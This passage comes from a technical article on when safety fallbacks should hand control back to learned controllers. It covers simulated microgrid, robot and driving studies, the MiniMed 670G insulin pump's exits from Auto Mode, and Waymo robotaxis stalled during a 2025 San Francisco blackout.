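If δ is 0.3 and the designer wants α to be at most 0.01, the gate has to refuse the command on dry ground at least 69% of the time. Retraining the network can't lower this minimum, because the sensors don't provide the missing information.

#### Testing again and again

The simulation rule tests the network at every step until it passes. If each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad network, the chance of a wrong pass is 40% within 10 tests and 92% within 50. Wan and colleagues describe this problem for controllers that keep proposing commands until one is accepted. On the pendulum, the fallback held control for about 160 steps per run in which it took over, enough for many tests. If the errors came from a wrong model, though, they would be much the same at each test, and repetition would add little risk.

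#### The return rule also sets how much the network learns

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022), Damare, Roy and colleagues combined retraining with a return rule that estimates whether the forward switch will go at least *m* steps without triggering. They tested it on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network had to keep the solar panels' output voltage within 3% of its reference value, issuing a new command every 3.2 milliseconds.

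The network was good, so Damare and colleagues searched for starting states that would make it fail. Out of 100,000, they found 8, 6 and 5 for three configurations of the microgrid. They ran the system from each of these states in turn, retraining the network while the fallback was in control, and then tested the network from the same states again. The length of each hold depended on *m*:

| *m* | Average hold, first configuration (steps) | Total updates, first configuration | Network alone after retraining, all configurations |
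|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 56 | still failed from some of the states |
| 3 | 11 | 88 | failed from none |
| 4 | 16 | 128 | failed from none |

Damare and colleagues also describe the return condition as a heuristic that doesn't affect safety. This held for the whole system in their tests, since the fallback prevented every violation. But the network learns only while the fallback is in control, and when a rule returned control too soon, the network still made dangerous mistakes. If the forward switch might ever fail, a slightly longer hold would make the machine safer. The evidence is limited, because there were only 19 states and the retest used the same ones. It suggests that a few dozen updates can fix specific failures, even if the rover needed tens of thousands to improve in general.

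Retraining also has to be fast enough for the machine being controlled. On a laptop, it finished an average of 0.285 milliseconds after the return condition was met, less than a tenth of one control step.

### Learning from the fallback after all

Damare and colleagues compared shadow mode with training on the fallback's own commands and found similar benefits. They prefer the fallback's commands because these require only a record of what happened, not a simulation. Their result seems to contradict the pendulum experiment, in which networks trained on replacement commands failed every time. The difference may be that the microgrid network had already learned from penalties, and the command that triggered each takeover still went into the pool with its penalty. The pendulum networks started from scratch and were trained without penalties.

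Later designs have used the fallback's commands to train the network. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) calls the network the student and the fallback the teacher. The student's command is the sum of the network's output and a fixed part computed from a physical model. When the teacher takes over, the system replaces the network's output in the training data with the value that would have made the sum equal to the teacher's command.

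The teacher keeps control for a dwell time of at least

τ = (ln δ − ln *E*) / ln β

steps, rounded up. Here *E* measures how far the machine is from the teacher's goal at the takeover, δ is how close it has to get, and β is the fraction of *E* that remains after each step. If *E* is 1, δ is 0.1 and β is 0.9, the dwell time is 22 steps. Cao and colleagues give two reasons for it. It brings the machine well inside its limits, where the student has room to make mistakes, and it collects enough safe examples to correct the student.

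On a real four-legged robot, Cao and colleagues set the dwell time to 10 steps. A network trained only in simulation broke the safety limits, and so did one that kept learning on the robot without a teacher. With the teacher, the robot stayed within the limits from the first run. After 20 runs of 15 seconds, they turned the teacher off, and the student walked safely alone. They didn't test shadow mode on the robot, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of training data is better. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) uses the same student and teacher roles and adds the teacher's experience to the student's training pool.

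Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) argue in *Real-DRL* that earlier designs assume the fallback is guaranteed to be safe, which becomes doubtful when the real machine differs greatly from the model. Their teacher updates its model from the latest sensor data when it takes over. It also estimates how far the machine's behaviour departs from that model, and corrects its commands if the gap is too large.

The student gets control back as soon as the machine is inside an inner region of safe states. It learns from two pools of experience, its own and the teacher's. Near the edge of safety, more of each training batch comes from the teacher's pool. With typical settings and a batch of five, three samples come from the teacher's pool when a measure of danger is halfway to its limit, and all five do at the limit.

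One test compared designs on a simulated four-legged robot crossing rough ground with patches of ice. A version of the Neural Simplex Architecture hit an obstacle after two of the four waypoints. The full new design finished in 45 seconds, and its teacher alone finished in 56. The better fallback therefore probably explains most of the safety in this test, and the student mainly added speed. Each design has only one result, so the test doesn't show how often each would fail.

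### Deciding whether to accept an update

Retraining can make a network worse at things it used to do well. In 1,000 test runs, the rover's network ran out of time 35 times before retraining and 50 times after 50,000 updates, even though it triggered the fallback less than half as often. The simulation rule wouldn't detect this, because it checks only whether the network would trigger the forward switch in the next few steps.

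*Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (November 2026) leaves the original controller unchanged and adds learned recovery skills that adjust its commands when they are active. Updates happen between runs, in a resettable test environment. A new version must succeed at more of the tasks that previously failed while preserving earlier successes. If a limited search finds no such version, the old version stays in use. This process is much slower than retraining during a takeover, and it suits a warehouse robot that returns to base every night better than a rover that must continue its mission.

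Researchers disagree about how much checking an update needs. Under the theorem of Wan and colleagues, engineers can replace the learned controller without a new safety argument if they leave the gate and the fallback unchanged. But *Who Improves the Robot?*, an October 2026 survey, recommends that after a change to the learned controller, the monitor or the fallback, engineers check together the detection errors, response delays and ability to recover.

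The two positions are compatible because the theorem requires the gate's error rates to hold for every possible controller. A gate that computes safe commands from physics can meet that requirement, but a monitor whose alarm threshold engineers tuned on one network's behaviour can't, and retraining that network could make the threshold wrong. For such a monitor, the survey's point that recalibration needs evidence from the updated system applies each time the retrained network returns to control.

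Some causes also can't be fixed by updating the network. The survey notes that restoring an earlier version of a controller can't reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. Retraining might teach a network to steer with a bent wheel, but the fallback's recoverable region was calculated for a straight one. Unless the fallback updates its own model, as the teacher of Mao and colleagues does, it may no longer be able to recover the system once control returns to the network.

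## Planning the moment of return: Dynamic Simplex in simulated driving

In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) used CARLA, a driving simulator with towns, traffic and changing weather, to measure how much automatic return improves on a permanent latch. They also proposed a new return rule, in which the car's decision module simulates many possible versions of the road ahead before it returns control to the learned controller.

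In their design, the switch to the fallback has to happen at once, so the decision module uses a quick estimate. The return can wait a second or two because the fallback is already driving, which leaves time for a search.

### Scoring the two controllers

The decision module reconsiders the choice of controller whenever the car enters a new stretch of road, the weather or traffic changes, a sensor fails, or a monitor changes its alarm. For the forward switch, it gives each controller a score and picks the higher one:

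*R* = α₁ × speed − α₂ × collision.

"Speed" is the controller's expected average speed on a normalized scale, and "collision" is its likelihood of crashing. A neural network estimates both values from the road, weather, traffic and any camera faults. Luo and colleagues trained it on 111,800 simulated drives with each controller.

For the return, the score has a third term:

*R* = α₁ × speed − α₂ × collision − α₃ × switching.

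The switching cost is zero until a second switch happens, and then it is ω/*m*, where ω is the number of switches so far and *m* is the maximum possible number in the period the search covers. The forward switch has no such penalty, because a penalty could delay a rescue.

The weights are 1 for speed, 1 for collisions and 0.5 for switching, so crashes are penalized lightly. If the speed scale runs from 0 to 1, a controller that drives at full speed with a 40% likelihood of collision scores 0.6, while one that drives at half speed and never crashes scores 0.5. Luo and colleagues expect a real car to also have verified conditions that force the forward switch, but the car they tested relied on the estimates alone.

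### Simulating the road ahead

The search method is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores a branching set of futures by sampling them instead of working through them all. Each round goes like this:

1. Start from the car's current state and choose a controller.
2. Draw the next event at random, using models of weather, traffic, camera faults and alarms, and add the score for that step.
3. Choose again, and repeat until the simulated car reaches a situation that the search hasn't tried before. From there, pick controllers at random until the car has covered the next three road segments.
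4. Add up the scores, with each step counting 10% less than the one before, and credit the total to the choices made along the way.

The search runs for 500 rounds, favoring choices that have done well so far. If a new event happens before it finishes, the search restarts from the new state.

Suppose the fallback has just taken over, and a wet bend lies between two dry stretches of road. These scores, before any switching cost, are invented:

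| Controller | Dry road | Wet bend | Dry road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Fallback | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A rule that compares only the current scores returns control at once, takes it away at the bend and returns it again afterwards. With the 10% discount, this plan scores 1.54, but with *m* = 3 the switching penalties total 0.71, leaving 0.83. Waiting until after the bend scores 1.24 with no penalty, because only the original forward switch has happened by then. The search therefore keeps the fallback in charge until the car has passed the bend.

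Planning ahead helps in this example only because of the switching penalty. Each controller's score on a segment doesn't depend on which controller drove the previous one, so without the penalty, a one-step rule that picks the better controller for each segment would do just as well. Luo and colleagues never tested a one-step rule with a switching penalty, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the search.

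### Where a return is allowed

The car may return control on main roads, overpasses and freeways, but not at intersections, during lane changes or on roundabouts. It may have to change speed before a handover, because the two controllers handle different speeds. To save computing, only one controller normally runs at a time, so the incoming one first runs in shadow mode until it has caught up with the car's state. This delay does no harm on a return, but in a forward switch the learned controller has to keep driving until the other controller is ready.

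Luo and colleagues also ran the car without these rules. The rules made little difference on three of the four test tracks. On the freeway, the planning design failed in none of 30 runs with the rules and in 4 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Its median time was 25 seconds shorter without the rules.

### One-way switching against planned return

The learned controller in the tests was a neural network that steers by three cameras. The fallback was CARLA's own autopilot, which gets some of its information, such as the positions of traffic signs, directly from the simulator. Luo and colleagues compared five configurations:

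- the learned controller alone
- the fallback alone
- a one-way design that never returns control
- a design that returns control on a one-step comparison of scores
- the design that plans the return

Each configuration drove each track 30 times, starting in random weather. The table gives median travel times in seconds, with the number of failed runs in brackets.

| Configuration | Track 1: downtown | Track 2: suburb | Track 3: freeway | Track 4: tunnel and city |
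|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned alone | none finished (30) | 92 (1) | 291 (1) | 85 (0) |
| Fallback alone | 253 (0) | none finished (30) | 607 (0) | 186 (0) |
| One-way switch | 251 (0) | none finished (30) | 565 (1) | 146 (0) |
| One-step return | 129 (2) | 108 (0) | 427 (1) | 117 (0) |
| Planned return | 152 (1) | 111 (0) | 362 (0) | 106 (0) |

Planned return cut travel time by 39% downtown, 36% on the freeway and 27% on the tunnel track compared with the one-way design. On the freeway, the learned controller alone was 316 seconds faster than the fallback alone. The one-way design kept 13% of that advantage, one-step return 57% and planned return 77%.

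Planned return was faster than one-step return on the freeway and the tunnel track, even though it gave control back less often (on the freeway, 3.0 times per run compared with 4.7 for one-step return). Handovers take time, so returning control at every opportunity can be slower than waiting for a good one. But one-step return was 23 seconds faster downtown.

#### The track where latching always failed

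On the suburban track, the learned controller alone finished 29 of 30 runs, while the fallback alone and the one-way design each finished none. The forward switch must have fired in every one-way run, leaving the fallback permanently in control.

Luo and colleagues measure safety with an infraction score. Half of the score is the share of the route completed, a quarter is for not hitting other vehicles, and a quarter is for not hitting anything else. The one-way design's median score here was 0.58. A run with that score either covered 16% of the route without a collision or covered 66% and hit vehicles or other objects, but not both. Luo and colleagues call the fallback "erratic" but don't explain what went wrong.

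They also write that the one-way design was the safest of the Simplex variants, but their figures don't support this. Over all four tracks, it failed 31 times in 120 runs, compared with 3 for one-step return and 1 for planned return. Even without the suburban track, it only ties with planned return, at 1 failure each in 90 runs.

After a permanent latch, the car depends entirely on the fallback, which here was an unverified autopilot. Returning control to the learned system limited how long the car was exposed to the autopilot's weaknesses.

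### A blocked camera

In a second set of runs, Luo and colleagues blocked the car's centre camera at a random moment and left it blocked. In a third set, sun or heavy rain could block it temporarily. The table gives failures out of 30, first for permanent blockage and then for temporary blockage.

| Configuration | Downtown | Suburb | Freeway | Tunnel and city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned alone | 30 / 30 | 5 / 0 | 28 / 3 | 9 / 1 |
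| Fallback alone | 0 / 0 | 30 / 30 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One-way switch | 0 / 0 | 30 / 30 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| One-step return | 10 / 2 | 15 / 11 | 8 / 8 | 0 / 0 |
| Planned return | 0 / 0 | 6 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

When all the cameras worked, one-step return looked almost as safe as planned return. With a permanently blocked camera, one-step return failed 33 times and planned return 6 times. Downtown and on the freeway, where the fallback was reliable, one-step return with the blocked camera had 18 failures in 60 runs, while never returning control had none.

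With temporary blockages, planned return failed 3 times and one-step return failed 21 times, even though planned return gave control back slightly more often on every track. The difference came from when the returns happened. Luo and colleagues don't trace individual failures, but a likely reason is that the one-step rule is based only on the current stretch of road. A network with a blocked camera may score well on an easy stretch, regain control there, and then reach a stretch where it needs the camera. Planned return's search carries a lasting fault forward into the segments it simulates.

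When the camera stayed blocked, planned return was only slightly faster than the one-way design, taking 158 seconds instead of 163 downtown and 492 instead of 514 on the freeway. This makes sense, because a learned controller is less useful without a clear camera image.

But the one-way design was also faster downtown with a blocked camera than without one, at 163 seconds against 251. A blocked camera can't speed up a car, so the single forward switch more likely came early in one set of runs and late in the other. Part of the 99-second gain in the first table may therefore be luck. The figures for the tunnel track are also doubtful, because all five medians are identical across all three sets of runs, which looks like a copying error.

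The estimates also had an advantage because Luo and colleagues trained the network that scores the controllers on the same 50 road segments that make up their tracks. Its scores would probably be worse on unfamiliar roads, and both the forward switch and the search depend on them.

### How much search, and which weights

The time the search takes depends on the number of rounds. On a desktop computer with a 16-core processor, Luo and colleagues measured these averages:

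| Rounds per decision | Computing time (s) | Travel time (s) | Infraction score | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 235 | 0.95 | 6.25 |
| 500 | 0.94 | 197 | 1 | 5.42 |
| 1,000 | 1.64 | 232 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 | 231 | 1 | 3.33 |

With enough rounds, the search converges on the plan with the best score. The number of switches falls steadily as rounds increase, as expected, because each extra switch lowers the score. Travel time improves and then gets worse again. It is 35 seconds longer at 1,000 rounds than at 500, and the extra computing time is far too short to explain the difference. The result at 500 rounds, the setting used in the main tests, may be partly luck.

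Luo and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of the weights for speed and switching. Raising the switching weight gradually reduced the number of switches, and a low speed weight made trips longer. With the speed weight at 1 and no switching penalty, the car was fastest but had more collisions or failed runs. They kept the collision weight at 1 throughout because changing it could harm safety. That is a reason not to lower it, but raising it would have been worth testing because the chosen weights penalize a crash so lightly.

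### Learning the switching rule in advance

A decision module can also learn a complete switching rule before the machine runs, which makes each decision fast. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, look for the rule that uses the learned controller as much as possible without ever reaching an unsafe state. They use ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds rules that earn a high total reward, and build safety into the reward. Every unsafe state earns

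−*r*ₘₐₓ / (γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where *r*ₘₐₓ is the largest reward for a step, γ the discount per step and *n* the number of possible states.

This penalty is just large enough to make the highest-scoring rule safe, if any safe rule exists. Without the penalty, no run can earn more than *r*ₘₐₓ/(1 − γ) in total. A rule that depends only on the current state either reaches an unsafe state within *n* steps or starts repeating itself and never reaches one. Discounting therefore leaves at least a fraction γⁿ of the penalty, which still outweighs everything the run could earn, so unsafe rules score below zero and safe ones score zero or above. In the experiments, Miller and colleagues replace *n* with the length of a run. With γ = 0.995, a reward of 1 per step and runs of 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485.

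They also prove that some optimal safe rule depends only on the current state. A latched fallback needs memory, so in this setting a latch can't improve on the best unlatched rule. The result assumes that the decision module sees the whole state, so it doesn't cover a hidden fault that a trigger reveals, which is the case where a latch is useful.

Miller and colleagues compared the learned rule with a standard one that computes where the learned controller might take the vehicle and switches if that could be unsafe. The table gives the average share of time the vehicle spent under the learned controller in 100 randomized runs per scenario.

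| Scenario | Learned rule | Standard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following a leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| Following a leader past an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft among buildings and terrain | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four vehicles following a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither rule had a safety violation in these runs. With four followers, the learned rule took 6 milliseconds per decision and the standard one took 876. But the learned rule did worse than the standard one in two of the five scenarios, so training hadn't found the optimum there. The safety proof covers only the optimum, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained network is safe.

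More time under the learned controller isn't always better, either. In the cruise control scenario, the unverified controller always accelerates or brakes at full strength. When Miller and colleagues rewarded keeping the right position behind the leader, the resulting rule used that controller only 5.6% of the time.

#### When the switch can't be undone

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) trains a switch for a six-rotor drone whose fallback turns off the motors and opens a parachute. Control cannot be returned after that, so a false alarm ends the flight. The penalty is 1 point for leaving the permitted area and α for opening the parachute. If α is 0.1, opening the parachute is worthwhile when the drone's chance of leaving the area is above roughly 10%.

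A one-way switch is also hard to train. Reinforcement learning usually involves occasional random actions, and here a single one can end the flight. If 1% of actions were random and half of those opened the parachute, fewer than 1% of practice flights would last 1,000 steps, so training would include very few successful missions. Lazarus and colleagues therefore had to explore more carefully. They also used a simple weighted sum of features instead of a neural network so that engineers could verify the switch.

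### Newer learned rules

In *DUGM-R*, Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026) built a learned return rule for an indoor robot that moves among pedestrians. They recorded 50,000 simulated runs of the finished learned controller and trained a network on them to score the risk of a collision within the next four seconds if that controller keeps driving. The fallback takes over at a score of 0.634 and returns control at half that score, 0.317. On runs held back from training, the 0.634 threshold caught 90% of dangerous cases, with a false alarm rate of 1.14%. The score isn't a calibrated probability, so 0.317 doesn't mean a 32% chance of a crash.

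Because the score evaluates the learned controller, it avoids the needless interventions that come from testing only the fallback. Feng and colleagues also train the fallback with the return of control in mind. They reward it for lowering the risk score and for the final outcome of the run, which discourages it from escaping to a place where the robot can't finish its task.

Like Luo's estimates, such scores are only as reliable as their training data. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026), a learned estimate decides when a simulated hopping robot should switch to its fallback. The robot fell short of the 99% target success rate, which the paper attributes to the learned controller taking it into states unlike those in the training data. The fallback still helped, raising successes by 7.9% on average when disturbances were stronger than in training.

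Gatekeeper, a method that Kim and colleagues review, uses a model instead of a trained score. At each update, it looks for the latest moment the learned controller could hand over to the fallback and keep the machine safe throughout. If a rover's network is about to steer around an obstacle, gatekeeper would let it keep driving, or regain control, where a one-step check would not. To do this, gatekeeper must predict the network's commands over the whole period.

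*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) starts with a fallback that reliably reaches a goal and aims to build a faster system that reaches it just as reliably. The guarantee doesn't cover avoiding collisions on the way. The decision module uses the learned controller's estimate of its future reward, which training usually produces anyway. The learned controller acts at a given step only if its current estimate beats the best recorded so far by a set margin, or if a random draw allows it, with a probability that shrinks over time.

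Both of the learned system's routes to control eventually run out. If the estimate starts at −500, can't exceed 0 and has to rise by 5 each time, it can allow at most 100 steps. If the random draw starts at a 50% chance and shrinks by 1% per step, it allows at most 50 more steps on average. These limits hold however long the run lasts, so the fallback eventually drives all the time, as it would with a latch. The proof that the system reaches its goal depends on this.

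## Devices in use that wait for a person: an insulin pump and automated cars

Apart from Auto GCAS, most of the designs described so far have run only in simulators or laboratories, and they return control without anyone's consent. An insulin pump and several automated cars in everyday use involve a person in the return. Their records show how long people take to respond and what happens in the meantime.

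### How the pump leaves automatic control

The MiniMed 670G, made by Medtronic, was the first insulin pump on the market to set part of its own dose. A sensor under the skin measures glucose. In *Auto Mode*, the pump uses the readings to adjust *basal* insulin, the steady background supply, with a target glucose level of 120 milligrams per decilitre (6.7 millimoles per litre). The user still has to enter meals.

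*Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes the program as a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard type that combines how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off, and how fast it is changing. It isn't a neural network, and it adapts to the patient only in a limited way, whereas the neural network in the simulated pancreas learned from its own bad commands. Medtronic's *MiniMed™ 670G System User Guide* says the pump collects data for 48 hours before Auto Mode can start, then bases the automatic dose on recent insulin delivery. The guide warns people not to use Auto Mode if they have practised pressing the pump's buttons in the last three days, because the pump would count the practice doses as real ones.

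The sensor is the part that needs watching, because the pump may give too much insulin if the sensor reads too high. Auto Mode doses from the sensor's readings all day, although the sensor's label doesn't allow dosing from them without a confirming fingerstick, in which the user tests a drop of blood in a separate meter.

The 670G therefore has two fallbacks. *Safe Basal* delivers insulin at a constant rate, calculated from the delivery history, and ignores the sensor. *Manual Mode* delivers the doses the user has programmed. The guide gives these triggers:

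| Trigger | Fallback | What brings back automatic dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Brief interference with the sensor signal, with no data for over 5 minutes | Safe Basal | The signal returns |
| Sensor calibration has expired | Safe Basal | The user calibrates with a fingerstick |
| Automatic dose at its minimum for 2.5 hours, or at its maximum for 4 hours | Safe Basal | The user enters a fingerstick reading |
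| Sensor may be reading too low | Safe Basal | The user enters a fingerstick reading |
| Fingerstick differs from the sensor by 35% or more | Safe Basal | The user enters another reading, or calibrates |
| 90 minutes in Safe Basal with the cause unresolved | Manual Mode | Fingerstick and other conditions |
| Sensor glucose at 300 mg/dL or more for 1 hour, or 250 or more for 3 hours | Manual Mode | Fingerstick and other conditions |
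| Sensor turned off, or delivery suspended for 4 hours | Manual Mode | Fingerstick and other conditions |

Most pump alarms also end Auto Mode. Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*, a help page, gives a blocked insulin flow as an example.

Only the first trigger in the table clears without action by the user. For the other triggers that lead to Safe Basal, the user has 90 minutes to take a meter reading before the pump drops to Manual Mode. Prolonged high glucose, a sensor that is turned off or a four-hour suspension sends the pump straight to Manual Mode. The 90-minute timer limits how long the pump can stay in Safe Basal, the milder of its two fallbacks, whereas the delivery robot's 12.45-second timer set a minimum time in the fallback.

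A routine sensor change can take longer than the 90 minutes and leave the pump in Manual Mode. A sensor lasts up to seven days, and the pump goes into Safe Basal when the user changes it. The new sensor can take two hours to warm up, and the guide says to calibrate it and then wait another 30 minutes before entering a reading for Auto Mode.

### Getting back into Auto Mode

To return to Auto Mode from Manual Mode, the user has to enter a new fingerstick reading. The sensor must also be giving good values, and no meal dose or temporary basal rate can be running. If delivery was suspended for four hours or longer, or an alarm reset the pump, Auto Mode stays locked for five hours while the pump updates its estimate of the insulin still active in the body. If the pump has been off for more than two weeks, it needs another 48-hour warm-up.

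The fingerstick is a good manual reset for most of the triggers. It takes a minute or two and measures glucose with a different instrument, so it provides information that the pump doesn't have. If the automatic dose has been at its maximum for four hours, a fingerstick helps show whether the sensor is wrong or the patient needs that much insulin.

The required glucose reading is less useful after a long period of high glucose, which a blocked or dislodged tube can cause. The alert tells the user to check the tube and test for ketones, a sign of dangerously low insulin, but the pump requires neither check before returning to Auto Mode. If the tube is blocked and the user only enters a reading, automatic control resumes with the tube still blocked, and the pump may exit Auto Mode again an hour later.

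Manual Mode can also leave the user without an automatic cut-off for low glucose. The 670G can stop insulin delivery when glucose is low or about to be, but Auto Mode turns these features off because it manages low glucose itself. When the pump leaves Auto Mode, they stay off until the user turns them back on. A user who sleeps through the exit, or clears the alert and goes back to sleep, spends the night on a fixed dose without the cut-off. The 670G's deeper fallback therefore protects the user less against low glucose than a pump that had never entered Auto Mode. Restarting the cut-off automatically would fix this.

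### What the waiting costs

The studies of the 670G measure the benefit of automatic control better than the harm of losing it. The trial that led to the pump's approval followed 94 adults and 30 adolescents for three months, without a randomised comparison group. Their time in the target range, usually 70 to 180 mg/dL, rose by 5.0 percentage points for adults and 6.8 for adolescents. A smaller study of children and adolescents, *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, also found more time in range in Auto Mode than in the preceding Manual Mode period. Both studies tested automatic control second, so training, attention and practice may explain some of the gain.

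The children in the smaller study left Auto Mode 5.1 times a week on average. The rate fell from 8.4 in the first two weeks to 4.2 in the third month, while daily calibrations fell from 4.3 to 3.4. Either the users got better at avoiding exits or their settings improved. The study doesn't give how long the exits lasted.

*Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* looked back at the records of 71 children who started automatic control in ordinary care. It gives both the share of time they wore a sensor and the share they spent in Auto Mode:

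| Time since starting | Wearing the sensor | In Auto Mode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 85% | 78% | 7 points |
| 3 months | 83% | 69% | 14 points |
| 6 months | 79% | 63% | 16 points |

Auto Mode can't run without a sensor, so the reset rule isn't responsible for time without one. If both figures are shares of the whole week, the rule can explain at most the time in the last column, which also includes lockouts and hours when a child or parent chose to turn Auto Mode off. The figures might also understate time in the fallback, because the guide treats Safe Basal as part of Auto Mode.

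Combining the two studies of children gives a rough estimate of how long each exit lasts. Fourteen percent of a week is 23.5 hours, so at 4.2 exits a week, each would last about 5.6 hours. A fingerstick takes far less time than that, so most of the delay would be time before anyone acts, because the user is asleep, at school or tired of the alarms.

Exits from automatic control seem to have a modest direct effect on glucose. The adolescents in the approval trial gained about 98 minutes a day in range. If that gain is spread evenly over the day, losing 14% of it means about 14 fewer minutes in range. This estimate is probably too low, since some exits happen because glucose has been very high for hours, when automatic control might matter most.

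A user who stops using the system loses its full benefit every day. The review *Closed-loop systems* reports that 33% of adults had stopped using the 670G's system after 12 months and 30% of children after 6 months. The main reasons were sensor error alerts, too much work with calibrations and fingersticks, and too many alarms. All three are part of the burden of a manual reset, although this sensor would need calibration under any return rule. A smaller share stopped in the Australian group (10 of 71 children).

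*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, another review, also lists causes unrelated to resets: insurance and supply problems, discomfort from wearing the devices, disappointment with the results and other life stress. In one diverse group of adults, 31% never turned automatic control on, so waiting for resets can't have put them off. The review also notes that people with poorer glucose control at the start tend to use the algorithm less, although they have the most to gain, so a system that needs frequent attention to stay on suits them particularly badly.

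None of these studies compared a pump that waits for a fingerstick with an otherwise identical pump that returns to automatic control by itself, so they can't show how many of the users who gave up would have stayed with the second kind.

### Fewer exits in later pumps

Medtronic's later pump, the 780G, keeps the same type of controller. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, a review of pumps sold in Europe, describes its adaptive insulin limits and its choice of two sensors, the newer of which needs no fingerstick calibration. The 780G can also deliver correction doses by itself. These changes should reduce the time the pump spends stuck at its maximum dose, which was one of the triggers for Safe Basal.

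Exits from automatic control became much rarer with the newer algorithm. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial in adolescents and adults, participants left automatic control 1.2 times a week and spent over 94% of their time in it. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found 0.9 exits a week among 4,120 users, with 94.1% of their time in automatic control. The comparison with the 670G is loose because the groups differ in age and perhaps in enthusiasm, but the difference in exit rates is large.

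Of the 1.2 weekly exits in the trial, 0.3 happened because users turned the feature off. Another 0.3 happened because Safe Basal timed out when nobody had calibrated the sensor, and 0.2 because it timed out when the sensor had expired. So at least 0.5 of the weekly exits, about 40%, happened because the user didn't do something within the time limit. About a quarter of exits were at night.

The improvement probably doesn't come from less finger-pricking, since the 4,120 users still tested their blood 3.4 times a day, as often as the children calibrated the 670G after three months. There is also little sign that users return to automatic control sooner. They spent 4.2% of the week in Manual Mode, which is about 7 hours, or nearly 8 hours per exit. A few people who left automatic control off for days could account for much of that average. Still, in the formula for the learned controller's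 share of time, 1/(1 + *pD*), the newer pump seems to have reduced *p*, the rate of triggers, and left *D*, the length of the wait, about the same.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 homes and businesses lost power. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at or in the middle of intersections with their hazard lights blinking.

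Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request a "confirmation check" from a remote worker before it crosses. The car waits until somebody answers, which makes this a small manual reset with standing still as the fallback. The driving system itself makes the request, rather than a separate decision module as in a Simplex design.

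The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The first lights failed around noon. The trouble came at about 5 pm, when requests began to far exceed their usual volume and answers slowed down, according to a filing by Waymo (2026) to California's utilities regulator. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of cases the car drove on by itself, and workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo notes that the count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. At two minutes each, the stops total at least 53 hours, but the filing doesn't include their actual lengths or how long the cars waited for an answer.

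*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Firefighters going to the burning substation had to move a third at about 2:20 pm, well before the spike in requests.

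Stopping protects a car's passengers and anyone it might have hit, but it doesn't help other people who need to use the road. The braking rover could stop anywhere because nobody was behind it. A taxi stopped in an intersection is safe only for a while, and waiting ten minutes for a reset may be worse than crossing cautiously.

The link to the remote workers could also fail. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that cars lost contact when the cellular network went down, and that there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Waymo attributes the stops to the backlog, which fits better with most of the stopped cars later driving on. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted in the same report, argued that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that regulators had been wrong to require one.

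### Many requests at once

A remote worker can help a car anywhere, so a company needs far fewer workers than cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars. If each answer takes 30 seconds, they can handle 140 requests a minute, or nearly three an hour for every car, which is plenty if the requests are spread out.

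In a blackout, many cars can request help at once. As an invented example, suppose that 300 cars in one city send a request within the same minute and 20 workers are free. If each request takes 30 seconds, the workers need 15 rounds and the last car waits seven and a half minutes. A manual reset therefore causes much longer delays when many triggers share a cause than when the same number occur independently. The pump doesn't have this problem, since each user has only one pump.

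The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported in its summary of a city hearing that the same staff shortage also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 pm, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city says it had similar trouble in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response.

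Stopped cars can also block each other. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, workers may have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. A correct answer for one car may be useless until another car has moved.

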